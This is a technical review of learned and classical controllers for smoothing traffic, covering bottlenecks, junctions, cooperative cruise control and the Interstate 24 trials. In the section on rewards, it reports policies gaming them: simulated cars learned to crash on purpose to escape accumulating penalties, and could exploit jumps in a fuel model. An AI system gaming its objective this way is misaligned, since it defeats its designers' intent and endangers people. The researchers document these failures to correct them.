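In a further test at 10 per cent AVs, the researchers removed the vehicle count and the road speeds. Outflow fell by about 100 vehicles an hour, to roughly 1,790, still about 15 per cent above the baseline. They could not establish how the cars kept outflow above the baseline. The AVs may have estimated the state of the bottleneck from the vehicles they could see, or their movements may have served as signals to one another.

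The inputs described as "local" went beyond what a real car's radar could provide. The simulated radar had unlimited range, and other vehicles never blocked its view. The network also seems to have received a flag showing which visible vehicles were AVs, which radar cannot measure. Limiting the range to 140 or even 20 m did little harm to the policies trained at varying rates, but those policies still had the road data, so the test does not show how a car with a realistic radar and no road data would perform.

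All the main results also assume that nobody changes lanes. When the researchers allowed lane changes without retraining, outflow fell sharply at low penetration rates, because drivers moved out from behind a waiting AV into whichever lane was moving. With more AVs, another soon reached the front of the queue, so the loss was small. The test may exaggerate the problem because simulated cars change lanes instantly, but training with lane changes allowed did not produce strong results. Vinitsky and colleagues propose painting lines that forbid lane changes before the bottleneck, which would be cheap but would make the scheme depend on the road authority.

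### A shared reward that still went wrong

All the AVs received the same reward, but each stopped collecting it when it left the simulated road, so their interests could conflict. At the two-car merge, a car that goes while the other waits now receives 0 instead of 2, because it leaves before the reward arrives. If the other car goes with probability $p$, the expected reward is $p$ for going and $2p$ for waiting. Waiting is therefore better whenever $p > 0$, and if both cars learn this, neither moves.

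Such an outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no car can do better by changing only its own choice. Here it is also the worst outcome for everyone. Vinitsky and colleagues did not change the reward formula, but sent each departing vehicle back to the start of the road so that it continued to benefit from good flow. They switched this loop off when testing because the policy might have learned to exploit it. Another solution would be to keep rewarding cars after they leave, but this would give them credit for events they had hardly influenced.

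Rewarding each car for its own progress would cause the opposite failure. Each car gets through sooner by going, whatever the other does, so both go and the merge jams. Jang and colleagues found a similar problem with fuel. When the reward counted only the AV's own consumption, some controllers saved fuel for the AV but none for the traffic as a whole. When the reward also counted the consumption of the cars behind, fuel economy across the simulated traffic rose by 20 per cent. They lengthened the simulations and added inputs at the same time, so the new reward may not account for the whole improvement.

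### Junctions without traffic lights

The cars can also learn to take turns at junctions without signals. In *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections*, Yan and Wu (2021) simulated such junctions between single-lane roads, with no turning traffic. Every AV ran a copy of one small neural network, which could make the car accelerate, hold its speed or brake. Each AV received the speeds and distances of a few key vehicles near the junction, including some on the other approaches. The reward was the number of vehicles leaving the whole road network, minus five for each collision.

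The training method, REINFORCE, runs a simulation, adds up the reward that followed each action and makes the actions with above-average totals more likely. It does not use a critic. Although the reward did not specify this behavior, the AVs learned to act like a traffic light, holding back one road while a group of vehicles crossed from the other, and letting larger groups cross from the busier road.

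On a road with two such junctions, throughput came close to that of traffic lights with the best possible fixed timing. It was highest when a third of the vehicles were AVs. With 10 per cent, there were sometimes only three AVs on the roads, probably too few to control the junctions. With 100 per cent, about 30 cars had to learn to coordinate, and throughput was lower. The extra AVs could drive much as people do, so adding them should not make good control impossible. The lower throughput therefore suggests a problem with the training method, as did the unstable runs at 40 per cent on the Bay Bridge. At a single junction with traffic from all four directions, 50 per cent AVs did clearly better than a third, so the best share depends on the layout.

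Local control also let the policy transfer without further training to a grid of nine junctions, where it did better than the signal timings and priority rules Yan and Wu compared it with. A central network with a fixed number of inputs could not have transferred this way. Training directly on a large grid would be harder, because a reward for the whole grid gives very little information about any one car.

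### When identical cars need different roles

Giving every car the same policy can be a mistake even when the cars are mechanically identical. In *Analysis and Simulation of Cooperative Buffer Strategies for Traffic Wave Mitigation*, Korbmacher, Straub and colleagues (2025) gave each of 15 to 25 cars on a simulated ring its own network and trained the cars one after another with the same reward. In the best arrangement that emerged, one car kept a large gap and absorbed disturbances while the rest followed closely.

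They then proved that an arrangement of this kind is optimal under a simplified stability test. For cars that respond only to their gap and their own speed, the test requires

$$\sum_n T_n^2\;\ge\;\sum_n\frac{2}{a_n},$$

where $T_n$ is the time gap of car $n$ and $a_n$ is its response to each metre of gap. The speed of the traffic depends on the plain sum of the time gaps, and a smaller sum means faster traffic. Squaring favours one large gap over many medium ones. With 20 cars and $a_n=1$, equal gaps must be at least 1.41 s, for a total of 28.3 s. If 19 cars keep 1 s, the last needs about 4.6 s, and the total falls to 23.6 s. The same cars on the same ring can then travel 20 per cent faster.

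The test covers only small, slow disturbances on a closed ring. On a real road, other drivers would move into a gap of 4.6 s, and someone would have to be willing to drive the car that leaves it. In larger platoons, disturbances can also grow among the close followers before they reach the buffer. The researchers found that sharing the buffer role among several cars reduced both this growth and the time each car spent as a buffer. A shared network could do the same only if its inputs on each car included that car's role.

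### Learning from copies and from recordings

Recent work on general driving, including *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026), uses parameter sharing at a much larger scale and calls it self-play. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) trained up to 64 cars in each scene, with 800 different scenes in a batch. The number of learners in the Bay Bridge study is therefore no longer unusual, though the self-play policies learn to reach a destination safely rather than to improve traffic.

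A policy trained alongside copies of itself may rely too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports this problem on standard tests of policies intended for the streets of Tartu in Estonia, although they handled simulated junctions without collisions. *SPACeR* (2025) counters the problem by adding a reward for driving as people do. The reward comes from a large central model of human driving, which, like a critic, is needed only in training. Traffic-smoothing studies reduce the same risk by filling most of the road with simulated human drivers, but those drivers are only as realistic as the formula that controls them, such as the IDM.

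Training on recorded data would avoid both simulated drivers and trial and error on real roads. With several cars, however, each car's action may be common in the recordings while the combination never occurs, so the data don't show what would follow. Liu, Xie and Xiong (2026), in *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model*, train several models to predict traffic and then train the policy in the traffic they predict. Where the predictions differ, the method lowers the predicted reward and can cut the training run short. It also reconstructs the density and speed along the whole road from what the individual cars observed, using the rule that vehicles do not appear or vanish between one stretch and the next. Central training therefore needs no road sensors, and each finished policy uses only its own car's recent history. However, the million or so recorded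 steps came from a simulator, so the method has not yet been shown to learn from real traffic.

### Copying an expert that sees the whole road

If a good controller with road-wide data already exists, the cars can learn by imitating it instead of by trial and error. Kreidieh, Fu and Bayen (2022), in *Learning energy-efficient driving behaviors by imitating experts*, simulated a mile of Interstate 210 in Los Angeles with 5 per cent AVs. They trained a policy to imitate FollowerStopper, the hand-written rule from the Arizona track, with its desired speed set to that of the traffic downstream. The policy had to choose the same accelerations without knowing that speed.

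A copy that learns only from the expert's own driving fails because its small errors take it into situations the expert never entered, where it has no example to follow. Kreidieh and colleagues therefore used an algorithm called DAgger, in which the copy drives, the expert labels each situation with the action it would have taken, and the copy continues training on the enlarged set of examples. They repeated this 100 times.

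They also had to change the expert and the copy's inputs. FollowerStopper holds its desired speed however large the gap becomes, so the copy could not learn from it how to close a gap opened by mistake. They added a term that raises the speed as the gap grows, by about 2 m/s at 50 m. Without this term, the copy left very large gaps, other drivers changed lanes around them, and waves continued in the neighbouring lanes. They also gave the copy five earlier observations, two seconds apart, because ten seconds of readings often show whether traffic ahead is generally slow or the leader has just braked, which a single reading of the leader's speed cannot show.

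The copy reached 34.4 miles per gallon, compared with 34.5 for the expert and 29.6 without AVs. Both reduced the average size of accelerations by about 60 per cent and lowered throughput by about 2 per cent. Without the earlier observations, accelerations were about 15 per cent larger than the expert's. The copy performed slightly worse than the expert at 2.5 per cent AVs, and the gap was larger when the simulated drivers behaved very differently from those in training.

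Jang and colleagues report a similar test of a controller that was a candidate for the Interstate 24 trial but was not used in it. Over ten simulated scenarios, an expert with live data on the road ahead saved an average of 16.57 per cent of energy. The copy, which had data only on its own car and the car in front, saved 14.50 per cent.

### How much the wider view is worth

Four simulated comparisons put a figure on what a car loses when it has only its own sensors.

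| Task | Gain with wider data | Gain with own sensors | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Bridge, outflow, 10% AVs | 22% | about 15% | about 70% |
| Interstate 24, one trip with many waves, miles per gallon, 4% AVs | 20.0% | 16.9% | 85% |
| Interstate 24, ten scenarios, energy, copied expert | 16.6% | 14.5% | 88% |
| Interstate 210, miles per gallon, copied expert, 5% AVs | 16.6% | 16.2% | 98% |

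The second row comes from Lichtlé and colleagues, who tested their controller with and without the Speed Planner's target speeds.

A policy loses little performance when it can infer the missing information from the motion of the car ahead. In the Interstate 210 simulations, the missing information was the downstream speed. This speed stayed constant throughout each simulation, so a policy with a short history of observations did almost as well as one given the speed directly. Reinforcement learning can even outperform a rule that has the missing information. In another Interstate 210 simulation, described by Jang and colleagues, 10 per cent of the cars learned together using only their own speed, the leader's speed and the gap. Fuel use fell by 25 per cent with no loss of throughput. The rule-based controller FollowerStopper saved less fuel, although it was given the correct downstream speed.

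The Bay Bridge cars lost more performance because their control depended on the number of vehicles already in the bottleneck, most of which were out of sight. Their network also had no memory except a count of how long the car had been waiting. Giving it a history of observations might recover some of the missing 30 per cent, but nobody has tested this on the same road.

The Interstate 24 comparisons probably understate what good road data could add. The live speeds were averages over stretches of roughly half a mile and arrived about three minutes late. A jam moving backwards at 20 km/h covers a kilometre in that time. Fresher data would matter most when something changes suddenly, such as a crash beyond the next bend, because a car that only senses the one in front can't detect the change until that car's driver brakes.

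## How do learned controllers and cooperative cruise control compare?

CACC shortens the gap to the car ahead so that more cars fit in a lane, whereas a wave-damping policy lengthens it to give the car the room it needs to drive more steadily than the one in front.

Suppose the leader's speed swings 2 m/s above and below its average once every 40 seconds. If the follower held a steady speed, the difference between the shortest and longest gap would be $2\times40/\pi\approx25$ m. To reduce the swing by a fifth, the follower must let the gap vary by at least 5 m. At 10 m/s, the control law of a CACC car with a time gap of 0.6 s holds the gap close to 6 m plus the standstill distance, so the car copies almost the whole swing. With an ideal radio link, its swing is $1/\sqrt{1+\omega^2T^2}$ times the leader's, a reduction of only 0.4 per cent.

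Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) does little to remove a wave that arrives from the traffic ahead. It would take more than two CACC cars to offset the 1 per cent that one simulated human driver on Interstate 24 adds to the wave.

| | CACC | Learned wave-damping policy |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Short gaps that stay stable | Steadier speeds and less fuel use for all traffic |
| Information | Own sensors and the commanded acceleration of the car ahead | Own sensors, sometimes with data on the road ahead |
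| Gap | 0.6 s in road tests | Longer than human drivers keep |
| Equipped neighbours | One directly ahead | None for damping waves; many for controlling a bottleneck |
| Guarantee | Proof for identical, linear cars with known delays | Usually only simulated tests |
| Tuning | A few gains, plus measured lags and delays for each car model | A reward, a simulator and repeated training |
| Outside the design conditions | Falls back to ACC, which needs a longer gap | Hard to predict, so a fixed rule must guard against short gaps |

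The two approaches differ more in tuning than the table shows. An engineer can calculate a CACC design's shortest stable time gap before anyone drives the car. The designer of a learned policy finds out what behavior a reward produces only after training, and the result can vary from run to run, as it did for the Bay Bridge policies. Those policies were also sensitive to the share of AVs on the road. The share of equipped cars doesn't change a CACC car's formula, but it does affect how often the car can use it.

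### What happens when few cars have the equipment

Suppose a share $p$ of cars have CACC and the cars are in random order in one lane. The car ahead of a CACC car then also has CACC with probability $p$. A run of exactly $k$ equipped cars has probability $(1-p)p^{k-1}$, so the mean length of a run is

$$\sum_{k\ge1}k\,(1-p)\,p^{k-1}=\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

| Share of cars with the equipment | CACC cars able to use a short gap | Mean run of equipped cars | Gain in lane capacity from CACC | Mean number of other cars per equipped car |
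|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 1.05 | 0.1% | 19 |
| 20% | 20% | 1.25 | 2% | 4 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 14% | 1 |
| 90% | 90% | 10 | 66% | 0.1 |

The capacity column uses the earlier formula and assumes that the other cars have no radio. At 90 per cent, the formula gives about 3,650 vehicles per hour, close to a simulated figure of 3,600 that *Influence of CAV Clustering Strategies on Mixed Traffic Flow Characteristics* (2020) cites. Estimates for city junctions vary more. *Effect of Adaptive and Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control on Throughput* (2017) simulated a gain of 24 to 44 per cent with CACC on half the cars, whereas *Platoons of connected vehicles can double throughput in urban roads* (2015) argues that CACC gains no more than ACC until its share passes 50 per cent.

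Assuming that equipped cars are randomly ordered in traffic is pessimistic, because drivers can look for another equipped car. Caltrans, California's transport department, says that difficulty finding one is among the main obstacles to early use of CACC, and it funded research on displays that would help drivers do so. The US Department of Transportation (2025) summarises a study that treats platoons formed by chance as the worst case and organised platoons as the best. However, organising platoons takes extra lane changes, and when only 5 per cent of cars are equipped, the nearest one is often far away.

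A wave-damping car can act alone because it needs only room in front and a driver behind who benefits. When AVs make up 5 per cent of traffic, an average of 19 human drivers follow each one, and it must cut a 40-second oscillation by 17 per cent to cancel the growth they cause. Because the cars are in random order, about one AV in 13 has at least 50 human drivers behind it and would have to cut the oscillation by at least 39 per cent.

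*Leading Cruise Control in Mixed Traffic Flow* (2020) uses a test called head-to-tail string stability for such a line. It compares the last car's speed swing with the first car's and allows individual drivers to amplify a disturbance if another car makes up for it. With one AV and $n$ identical human drivers, the requirement at every frequency is

$$|\Gamma_{\text{AV}}(\omega)|\;|\Gamma_{\text{human}}(\omega)|^{n}\le1.$$

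A hand-written controller can also meet this condition. Wang (2018), in *Infrastructure Assisted Adaptive Driving to Stabilise Heterogeneous Vehicle Strings*, designed a rule to stabilise a mixed line of cars through a single connected car, using a roadside system that estimates how the other automated cars respond. FollowerStopper, which damped waves on the Arizona track, is also a hand-written rule. A lone car can help because of its controller's objective, whether that controller is hand-written or learned.

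One car can offset only a limited amount. If a drop in speed grew by 23 per cent per car, as it did with the seven ACC sedans, it would grow about fiftyfold over 19 cars. Even if an AV completely flattened the wave in front of it, a small disturbance just behind it could still become a jam before reaching the next AV.

Opening the gap also takes up road space. At 30 m/s, an extra 2 s in front of one car in 20 lengthens a 980 m group by 60 m, which lowers the lane's capacity by about 6 per cent. This is worthwhile if it prevents a breakdown that would cut the flow by the typical 20 per cent, but not if traffic would have kept flowing anyway.

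### Reinforcement learning for cars with a radio

Researchers have also applied reinforcement learning to CACC itself, using a neural network to replace or correct the usual formula. They then have to decide what the cars should send one another. In ordinary CACC, each car needs to send only its commanded acceleration.

In *DCT-MARL* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), each car sends its position, speed, acceleration and a timestamp ten times a second. The receiving car uses the timestamp to calculate the message's delay, which its network takes as input along with the car's own last command. A second network selects which senders' data to use, so the links change with traffic and radio conditions. In tests, the cars relied mostly on data from cars ahead but also made considerable use of data from cars behind.

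The cars in the design by Jiang, Choi and Sun (2024), in *Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, send lists of numbers whose meaning the networks work out in training. Messages first pass up the line from the last car to the first, then back down. If $o_i$ is what car $i$ observes, its messages to the car ahead and the car behind are

$$F_i=f_F(o_i,F_{i+1}),\qquad B_i=f_B(F_i,B_{i-1}),$$

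where $f_F$ and $f_B$ are networks that every car shares. Each car talks only to its neighbours, but the messages can carry information about the whole line. Their size stays fixed, so the same networks work in a platoon of any length. The car adds the resulting correction to the acceleration that the IDM would choose.

In the simulation, both passes of this relay finish within one 0.1 s step. But ten cars need 18 transmissions, one after another, which would take 0.36 s at the 0.02 s per message in the earlier CACC example. The cars could instead use their neighbours' messages from the previous step, but data from the far end of the line would then be up to 0.9 s old.

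Hua, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Communication-Efficient MARL for Platoon Stability and Energy-efficiency Co-optimization*, reduced what the cars exchange while they learn. On the road, each car uses data from the cars directly ahead and behind, and its network picks one of four settings for the gains in a standard car-following formula. During training, every car has its own network, and neighbours pull their networks' weights towards each other:

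$$w_i'=w_i+\varepsilon\sum_{j}\,[\,q(w_j)-q(w_i)\,].$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, the sum runs over the neighbours, and $q$ reduces each weight to −1, 0 or 1. Each weight then needs only two bits instead of the usual 32. The method treats weights of 0.01 and 5 as equal, so it corrects differences in sign but not in size. The saving would also do little to relieve a crowded radio channel on the road, because Hua and colleagues intend training to happen offline, before the cars are in use.

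### Did the learned versions beat good classical ones?

| Study | Simulation | Baselines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | Eight identical plug-in hybrids, 50 trials | Four other learning methods | Mean power 17.85 kW, against 17.97 to 18.94 kW |
| Jiang and colleagues | Ten cars behind leaders recorded on Interstate 80 in California | Two formulas for human drivers, three learning methods | Followers' accelerations 0.47 to 0.50 times the leader's, against 0.67 with the IDM |
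| Xu and colleagues | Six cars in the traffic simulator SUMO, with a model of the radio channel | One optimisation-based controller, three learning methods | Error index for the last car 0.103, against 0.312 with the optimisation-based controller |

None of the three tested its policy against a standard CACC formula like the one Ploeg and colleagues used. Hua and colleagues report an energy saving of up to 5.8 per cent over the weakest of the other learning methods. The saving over the best of them is 0.7 per cent, or 0.12 kW, which is smaller than the 0.3 to 0.5 kW by which each method's results varied between trials. Their policy also had the largest variation in speed of the five methods.

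They then compared a four-car version with recordings of commercial ACC cars at the ZalaZONE proving ground. The learned controller held the gap more steadily, with a standard deviation of 1.4 to 2.3 m against 3.7 to 5.4 m, but used the same energy to two decimal places. Since the recorded cars had no radio link, ordinary CACC might have reduced the variation as well.

The IDM is a weak baseline for a cooperative controller because it represents a driver without a radio. The version that Jiang and colleagues used is also string stable for small disturbances. With their parameters at 10 m/s, $f_v^2-f_l^2$ is about 1.05, which exceeds $2f_s$ at about 0.70. The learned policies damped disturbances more strongly than a line of IDM cars that was already stable. Their average time gaps were 1.4 to 1.5 s, more than twice the 0.6 s that the Infinitis held on a public highway, so the study leaves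 open whether they could work at the short gaps that make CACC useful.

Jiang and colleagues' design transferred well to longer platoons. After training with ten cars, it controlled 20 with a damping ratio of 0.52, compared with 0.57 for MADDPG trained on 20. In the 20-car test, the communicating cars spent more time within 1.5 seconds of a collision than cars running DDPG, a simpler method without messages. But they report two different sets of figures for the same ten-car DDPG test, with average speeds of 9.8 and 9.4 m/s, so the 20-car DDPG figures may be unreliable too.

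Xu and colleagues make the most demanding comparison. Their optimisation-based baseline compensates for delayed and lost messages, and their simulated radio signal fades with distance and obstacles. They tuned their learning algorithms by grid search but do not describe a similar search for the baseline, which might have performed better with tuning. Their network takes about 6 milliseconds per decision on a laptop-class processor, well within the 100 milliseconds available.

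The paper's measure of "string stability" is actually tracking error, the average squared error in gap and speed behind the car ahead. With the learned policy, this error rose from 0.086 for the first follower to 0.112 for the fourth, then fell to 0.103 for the fifth. The baseline did far worse, with error rising from 0.109 to 0.312, but the learned policy's error did not shrink steadily along the line either.

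None of the three rewards includes string stability directly. They favour correct gaps and speeds, smooth driving and safe distances, and any damping is a by-product that the researchers observed afterwards.

### From observing string stability to proving it

Most claims that a learned policy is string stable come from simulations of short lines of cars. *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (Hart, Okhrin and Treiber, 2021) tested five followers behind artificial and recorded leaders and found that disturbances did not grow along the line under a wide variety of conditions. *Bilateral Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Better-than-human Car-following* (Shi, Ai and colleagues, 2022) gave each car data on the cars ahead and behind, and reported better string stability than with human driving. *Autonomous Platoon Control with Integrated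 Deep Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (2022) bases its claim on a single manoeuvre in which the leader accelerates at 2 m/s² for ten time steps.

Such tests can miss disturbances that grow slowly. The simulated drivers on Interstate 24 amplify only oscillations that last longer than about 27 seconds, so a line of them could pass a test that consists of one brief acceleration. Even in the worst case, the disturbance would grow by only 5 per cent over five cars.

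Training can push a network towards stability. The string test needs only the network's response to small changes in gap, own speed and leader's speed, and differentiating the network gives all three. *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* (2025) estimates the network's equilibrium states, finds the one with the smallest stability margin and adds a penalty to increase that margin. Training must balance this penalty against other goals, so it does not guarantee stability, but a designer can repeat the test on the finished network.

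A proof that a neural network controller keeps a platoon stable has to cover every input in some range. *Robust Longitudinal Control for Vehicular Autonomous Platoons Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats the network as an unknown function whose output always lies between two straight lines. Established theory then gives conditions under which any such function keeps the platoon stable. The paper notes that these conditions do not cover disturbances or errors in the vehicle model.

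Shaham and Padır (2024), in *Learning a Stable, Safe, Distributed Feedback Controller for a Heterogeneous Platoon*, trained a second network as a certificate. Its output $V$ must be positive whenever any car has an error in gap or speed, and must fall at every step:

$$V(x_{k+1})\le(1-\varepsilon)\,V(x_k).$$

An optimisation program searches the whole permitted range of errors for a violation. If it finds none, the errors must die away. This search can take exponentially longer as cars are added, and it succeeded with at most three cars. With four, the method had not converged after 1,000 rounds of training, which took about 18 hours. The certificate covers only the stability of the platoon as a whole, so errors may still grow from car to car before they fade.

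Shaham and Padır trained a controller for 100 simulated cars without a certificate. The cars drove only 5 m apart at 20 to 25 m/s and did not collide in ten runs, although errors passed from car to car. A linear controller caused many collisions, but it was a weak baseline because it held a constant distance without a radio and so could not be string stable.

Delgado, Nguyen and Taghavifar (2026), in *Residual Learning-Based Control of Vehicle Platoons with ℓ2 Stability Guarantees*, avoided the exhaustive search by leaving most of the control to a classical CACC design. A very small network adds a correction, and its training limits how large that correction can be relative to its input. If the classical system amplifies a disturbance at most $\gamma_d$ times and the network amplifies its input at most $\gamma_m$ times, each car is stable when

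$$\gamma_d\,\gamma_m<1.$$

For example, if $\gamma_d$ is 5, the network's gain must stay below 0.2. A further limit on $\gamma_m$ guarantees string stability in the sense that the effect of disturbances on any car stays below a bound, however long the platoon is. The proof assumes that the engine and brakes deliver every command exactly, an assumption that fails in hard braking, when the car reaches its limits.

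Delgado and colleagues tested the design on three 4 kg model vehicles with a time gap of 1 s. Adding the network reduced the typical spacing error by 41 per cent for the first follower and 12 per cent for the second. Of these studies, this one compares classical and learned CACC most directly, because the same controller ran with and without the network. Better classical tuning might have achieved some of the same gain, since the controller's own estimate of disturbances took about a second to catch up with a change. A faster setting would have left the network less to correct but made the controller more sensitive to noise.

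These proofs apply to platoons in which every follower runs the controller. A car running a wave-damping policy drives among human drivers, so a similar guarantee would also need a limit on how strongly the drivers behind it amplify disturbances.

### Combining short and long gaps

The buffer strategy of Korbmacher and colleagues combines a long gap for the buffer car with short gaps for the rest. They also simulated it with 20 IDM cars on a 201 m ring. They kept the average time gap at 1 s, so a buffer car with a 6 s gap left 0.74 s for each of the others. With equal gaps, a wave persisted and the cars averaged 3.76 m/s. The buffer eliminated the wave and raised the average speed by 8 per cent to 4.05 m/s.

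This gain depends on the other cars' short gaps. If the buffer car opens its gap to 6 s and the others stay at 1 s, the time gaps add up to 25 s instead of 20 s, and a simple constant-time-gap model gives a speed one fifth lower. A lone AV among human drivers is in this position because it cannot make the others shorten their gaps.

The strategy also has weaknesses when most cars cooperate. With a different car-following formula, a single 6 s buffer could not remove the waves in the least stable case, but three buffers of 3 s each did. When the IDM simulation started from a jam, the smallest gap between cars was 1.3 m with the buffer and 1.9 m without it, so the buffer brought cars closer together before traffic improved.

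Korbmacher and colleagues have yet to compare the strategy with real ACC and CACC controllers. Their simulated cars had no radio. With radio, the CACC car in the earlier worked example is string stable at any time gap above 0.25 s, so a platoon of such cars could hold 0.74 s without a buffer. The long gap would then be useful mainly for absorbing waves from human drivers ahead or steadying the platoon when messages fail.

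## What has to change before a policy trained in simulation can drive a production car?

A policy that smooths simulated traffic can still fail on a real car, because the car responds late to commands and other drivers do things the simulator left out. CIRCLES, the research consortium that ran the 100-car test on Interstate 24, had to change almost every part of its controller before installing it on a fleet. Jang and colleagues describe five versions, the last of which was used in that test.

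### A simulator built from recorded drives

Training the controller required realistic traffic waves. A full simulation of the motorway would have contained thousands of cars, and its designers would have had to tune it until its waves resembled real ones. Road sensors give little help with this tuning because they record only counts and average speeds. Lichtle, Vinitsky and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying Traffic Smoothing Cruise Controllers Learned from Trajectory Data*, recorded real trips instead. They drove an instrumented car along 14.5 km of Interstate 24 and logged its speed, its acceleration, and the gap and closing speed to the car ahead. They trained on the 60 westbound trips, which had more congestion and totalled 772 km and 8.8 hours.

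In the single-lane simulator, the AV follows a car that replays one recorded trip, so it meets the same waves as the driver who made the recording. The simulated human drivers behind the AV show how much of each wave it passes on. With half a dozen cars, the simulator ran 2,000 steps per second, each covering 0.1 seconds of driving, which is 200 times faster than real time.

Gaining this speed made the simulation less realistic. The replayed car never responds to anything, and at first the simulation had no lane changes. The researchers left out their data on the car ahead of their own because it contained cut-ins, and whether a driver cuts in depends on the gap. A policy that keeps longer gaps would probably attract more cut-ins than the recordings show. In later work on Interstate 24, Lichtlé and colleagues added a lane-change model in which the chance of a cut-in depends on the gap and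 the leader's speed. They used it to test finished policies, but not to train them.

### Rewards that taught the wrong behavior

| Version | Output | Main changes | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceleration | Penalties for the AV's own fuel use and for harsh acceleration | Deliberate crashes, large gaps |
| 2 | Acceleration | A bonus for every step, and a penalty for gaps outside set limits | Crashes and large gaps continue; most policies worsen fuel economy |
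| 3 | Acceleration | Fuel use of the 24 following cars, longer simulations, the leader's earlier speeds | No crashes; fuel economy up 20%; gap stays at the permitted maximum |
| 4 | Acceleration | A penalty that grows with the gap, and target speeds from the Speed Planner | Reasonable gaps; fuel economy up 23% |
| 5 | Speed and gap settings of the factory ACC | No measured distance to the car ahead | Reasonable gaps; fuel economy up 23% |

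The first reward consisted entirely of penalties:

$$r=-c_0E-c_1a^2,$$

where $E$ is the rate of fuel use, $a$ is the acceleration, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are weights. Every further step lowered the total, so the simulated cars learned to crash and avoid the remaining penalties. If each step costs 0.5, for example, a full run of 1,000 steps scores −500, while a crash after 20 steps scores −10.

Version 2 added 1 to the reward at every step, which should have encouraged the policy to keep driving, but the crashes continued. The bonus may have been too small. *From Sim to Real* (Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2024) used a reward of the same form, weighted so that burning one gallon an hour exactly cancels the bonus. In Jang and colleagues' simulations, free-flowing cars averaged 72 mph and 37 miles per gallon, which is almost two gallons an hour. At that weight, each step would still score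 nearly −1, so crashing early would still give a higher total reward than driving on.

Version 3 ended the crashes, but the AV then kept the longest gap it could. Version 4 fixed this with a small penalty for each metre of gap.

Version 3 counted the fuel use of the following cars, but it also had longer simulations and extra inputs, so the fuel change may not have been the main reason it improved. Lichtle and colleagues tried a reward that included the following cars' fuel use, but got better results by counting only the AV's own. Their policy still raised the average fuel economy of the simulated line of cars by 11 per cent in congestion.

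A policy can also learn the wrong behavior from the fuel model. In a detailed model of one car, fuel use jumps at each gear change, and a policy can exploit the jumps by driving unsteadily around them. That might save fuel in that car but would make no sense in traffic with many kinds of car. Jang and colleagues therefore used smooth formulas that average out the jumps, so that driving at a constant speed uses the least fuel.

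### Limits on the gap

In the later acceleration-based versions, two fixed rules could override the network. The first was a failsafe based on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. On its own, this measure has an obvious flaw. Two cars travelling at the same speed have an infinite time to collision, even if they are a metre apart. The failsafe therefore exaggerates the AV's speed $v$ before subtracting the leader's speed $v_l$, and requires six seconds at the resulting closing speed:

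$$h_{\min}=6\left[v\left(1+\tfrac{4}{30}\right)+1-v_l\right].$$

If the gap is shorter than $h_{\min}$, the AV brakes at 3 m/s², regardless of what the network commands. When both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the bracket is $34+1-30=5$ m/s, so the minimum gap is 30 m, or one second of travel.

Rearranging the formula gives

$$h_{\min}=6+0.8\,v+6\,(v-v_l).$$

In steady traffic, the failsafe requires a gap of 6 m plus the distance the car travels in 0.8 s. Each metre per second of closing speed adds another 6 m. At 10 m/s the minimum gap is 14 m, slightly less than the 14.4 m that the simulated human drivers keep at that speed. The AV could therefore hardly follow more closely than they did, and had to smooth traffic by leaving a larger gap.

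The failsafe cannot handle an emergency stop by itself. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s with a gap of 30 m. The AV needs 150 m to stop at 3 m/s². Even if it responds instantly, it will hit the leader when the leader brakes harder than 3.75 m/s². Jang and colleagues used the failsafe mainly to improve training, and the real cars had other protections.

The second rule made the AV accelerate if the gap exceeded 120 m or six seconds, whichever was longer. The reward penalised use of either rule so that the policy would not depend on them.

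An earlier policy, which Lichtlé and colleagues prepared for a four-car pilot, handled long gaps badly. It had learned to stay within 120 m of its leader, so the later part of its training included no gaps above that distance. In a test at high speed with a gap of more than 150 m, it slowly decelerated, which made the gap longer. Such gaps occur on the road, for example when the leader changes lanes. The radar can also lose the leader on a sharp bend, and it then reports a distance of 250 m.

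The researchers corrected this by blending the network's output $\pi$ with a fixed acceleration of 0.75 m/s²:

$$a=(1-c)\,\pi+0.75\,c,\qquad c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(h-120)/10}}.$$

At a gap $h$ of 120 m the two have equal weight, and at 150 m the network has less than 5 per cent of the weight. A separate rule slows the car if it would reach a stationary leader in less than 6.5 seconds.

### Four cars on Interstate 24

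The pilot used Toyota RAV4s, whose control interface accepted a desired speed, whereas the policy produced an acceleration. Lichtlé and colleagues measured how the car responded and found that it approached a commanded speed with a lag of about 0.6 s:

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=\frac{v_{\text{cmd}}-v}{0.6}.$$

Commanding $v_{\text{cmd}}=v+0.6a$ produces the acceleration $a$. To accelerate at 1 m/s² from 20 m/s, the controller commands 20.6 m/s. A modified version of FollowerStopper then lowered the command if the gap was too short.

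The policy had to pass four tests before it drove in heavy traffic. The first was in Gazebo, a robotics simulator, where the cars responded differently from those in training and the lead car started and stopped sharply. In the second, a real car followed a simulated "ghost" car. The distance to the ghost replaced the radar reading, so a mistake would cause only a virtual collision. In the third, a passenger read the policy's desired speeds aloud and the driver tried to match them, ignoring any that seemed unsafe. In the last, the policy controlled the car on a fast road with little traffic.

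On 6 August 2021, four RAV4s running the policy and seven human-driven cars made three trips along Interstate 24 in a single lane. Two human drivers led the line, and AVs and human drivers alternated behind them. Other traffic cut in and out. The researchers then replayed the trips in their simulator and compared each simulated AV with the real one. In the example they show, the speeds matched closely and both cars kept a time gap of about three seconds, with small differences around cut-ins.

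The match shows that the real cars carried out the policy much as the simulated ones did. It is weaker evidence about the human drivers behind them, and most of the hoped-for fuel saving depends on those drivers. The replay also assumed that other cars would have cut in at the same moments whatever the AV did. There was little congestion that day. The reported 8 per cent improvement in the AVs' fuel economy comes from the replay, not from measurements on the road.

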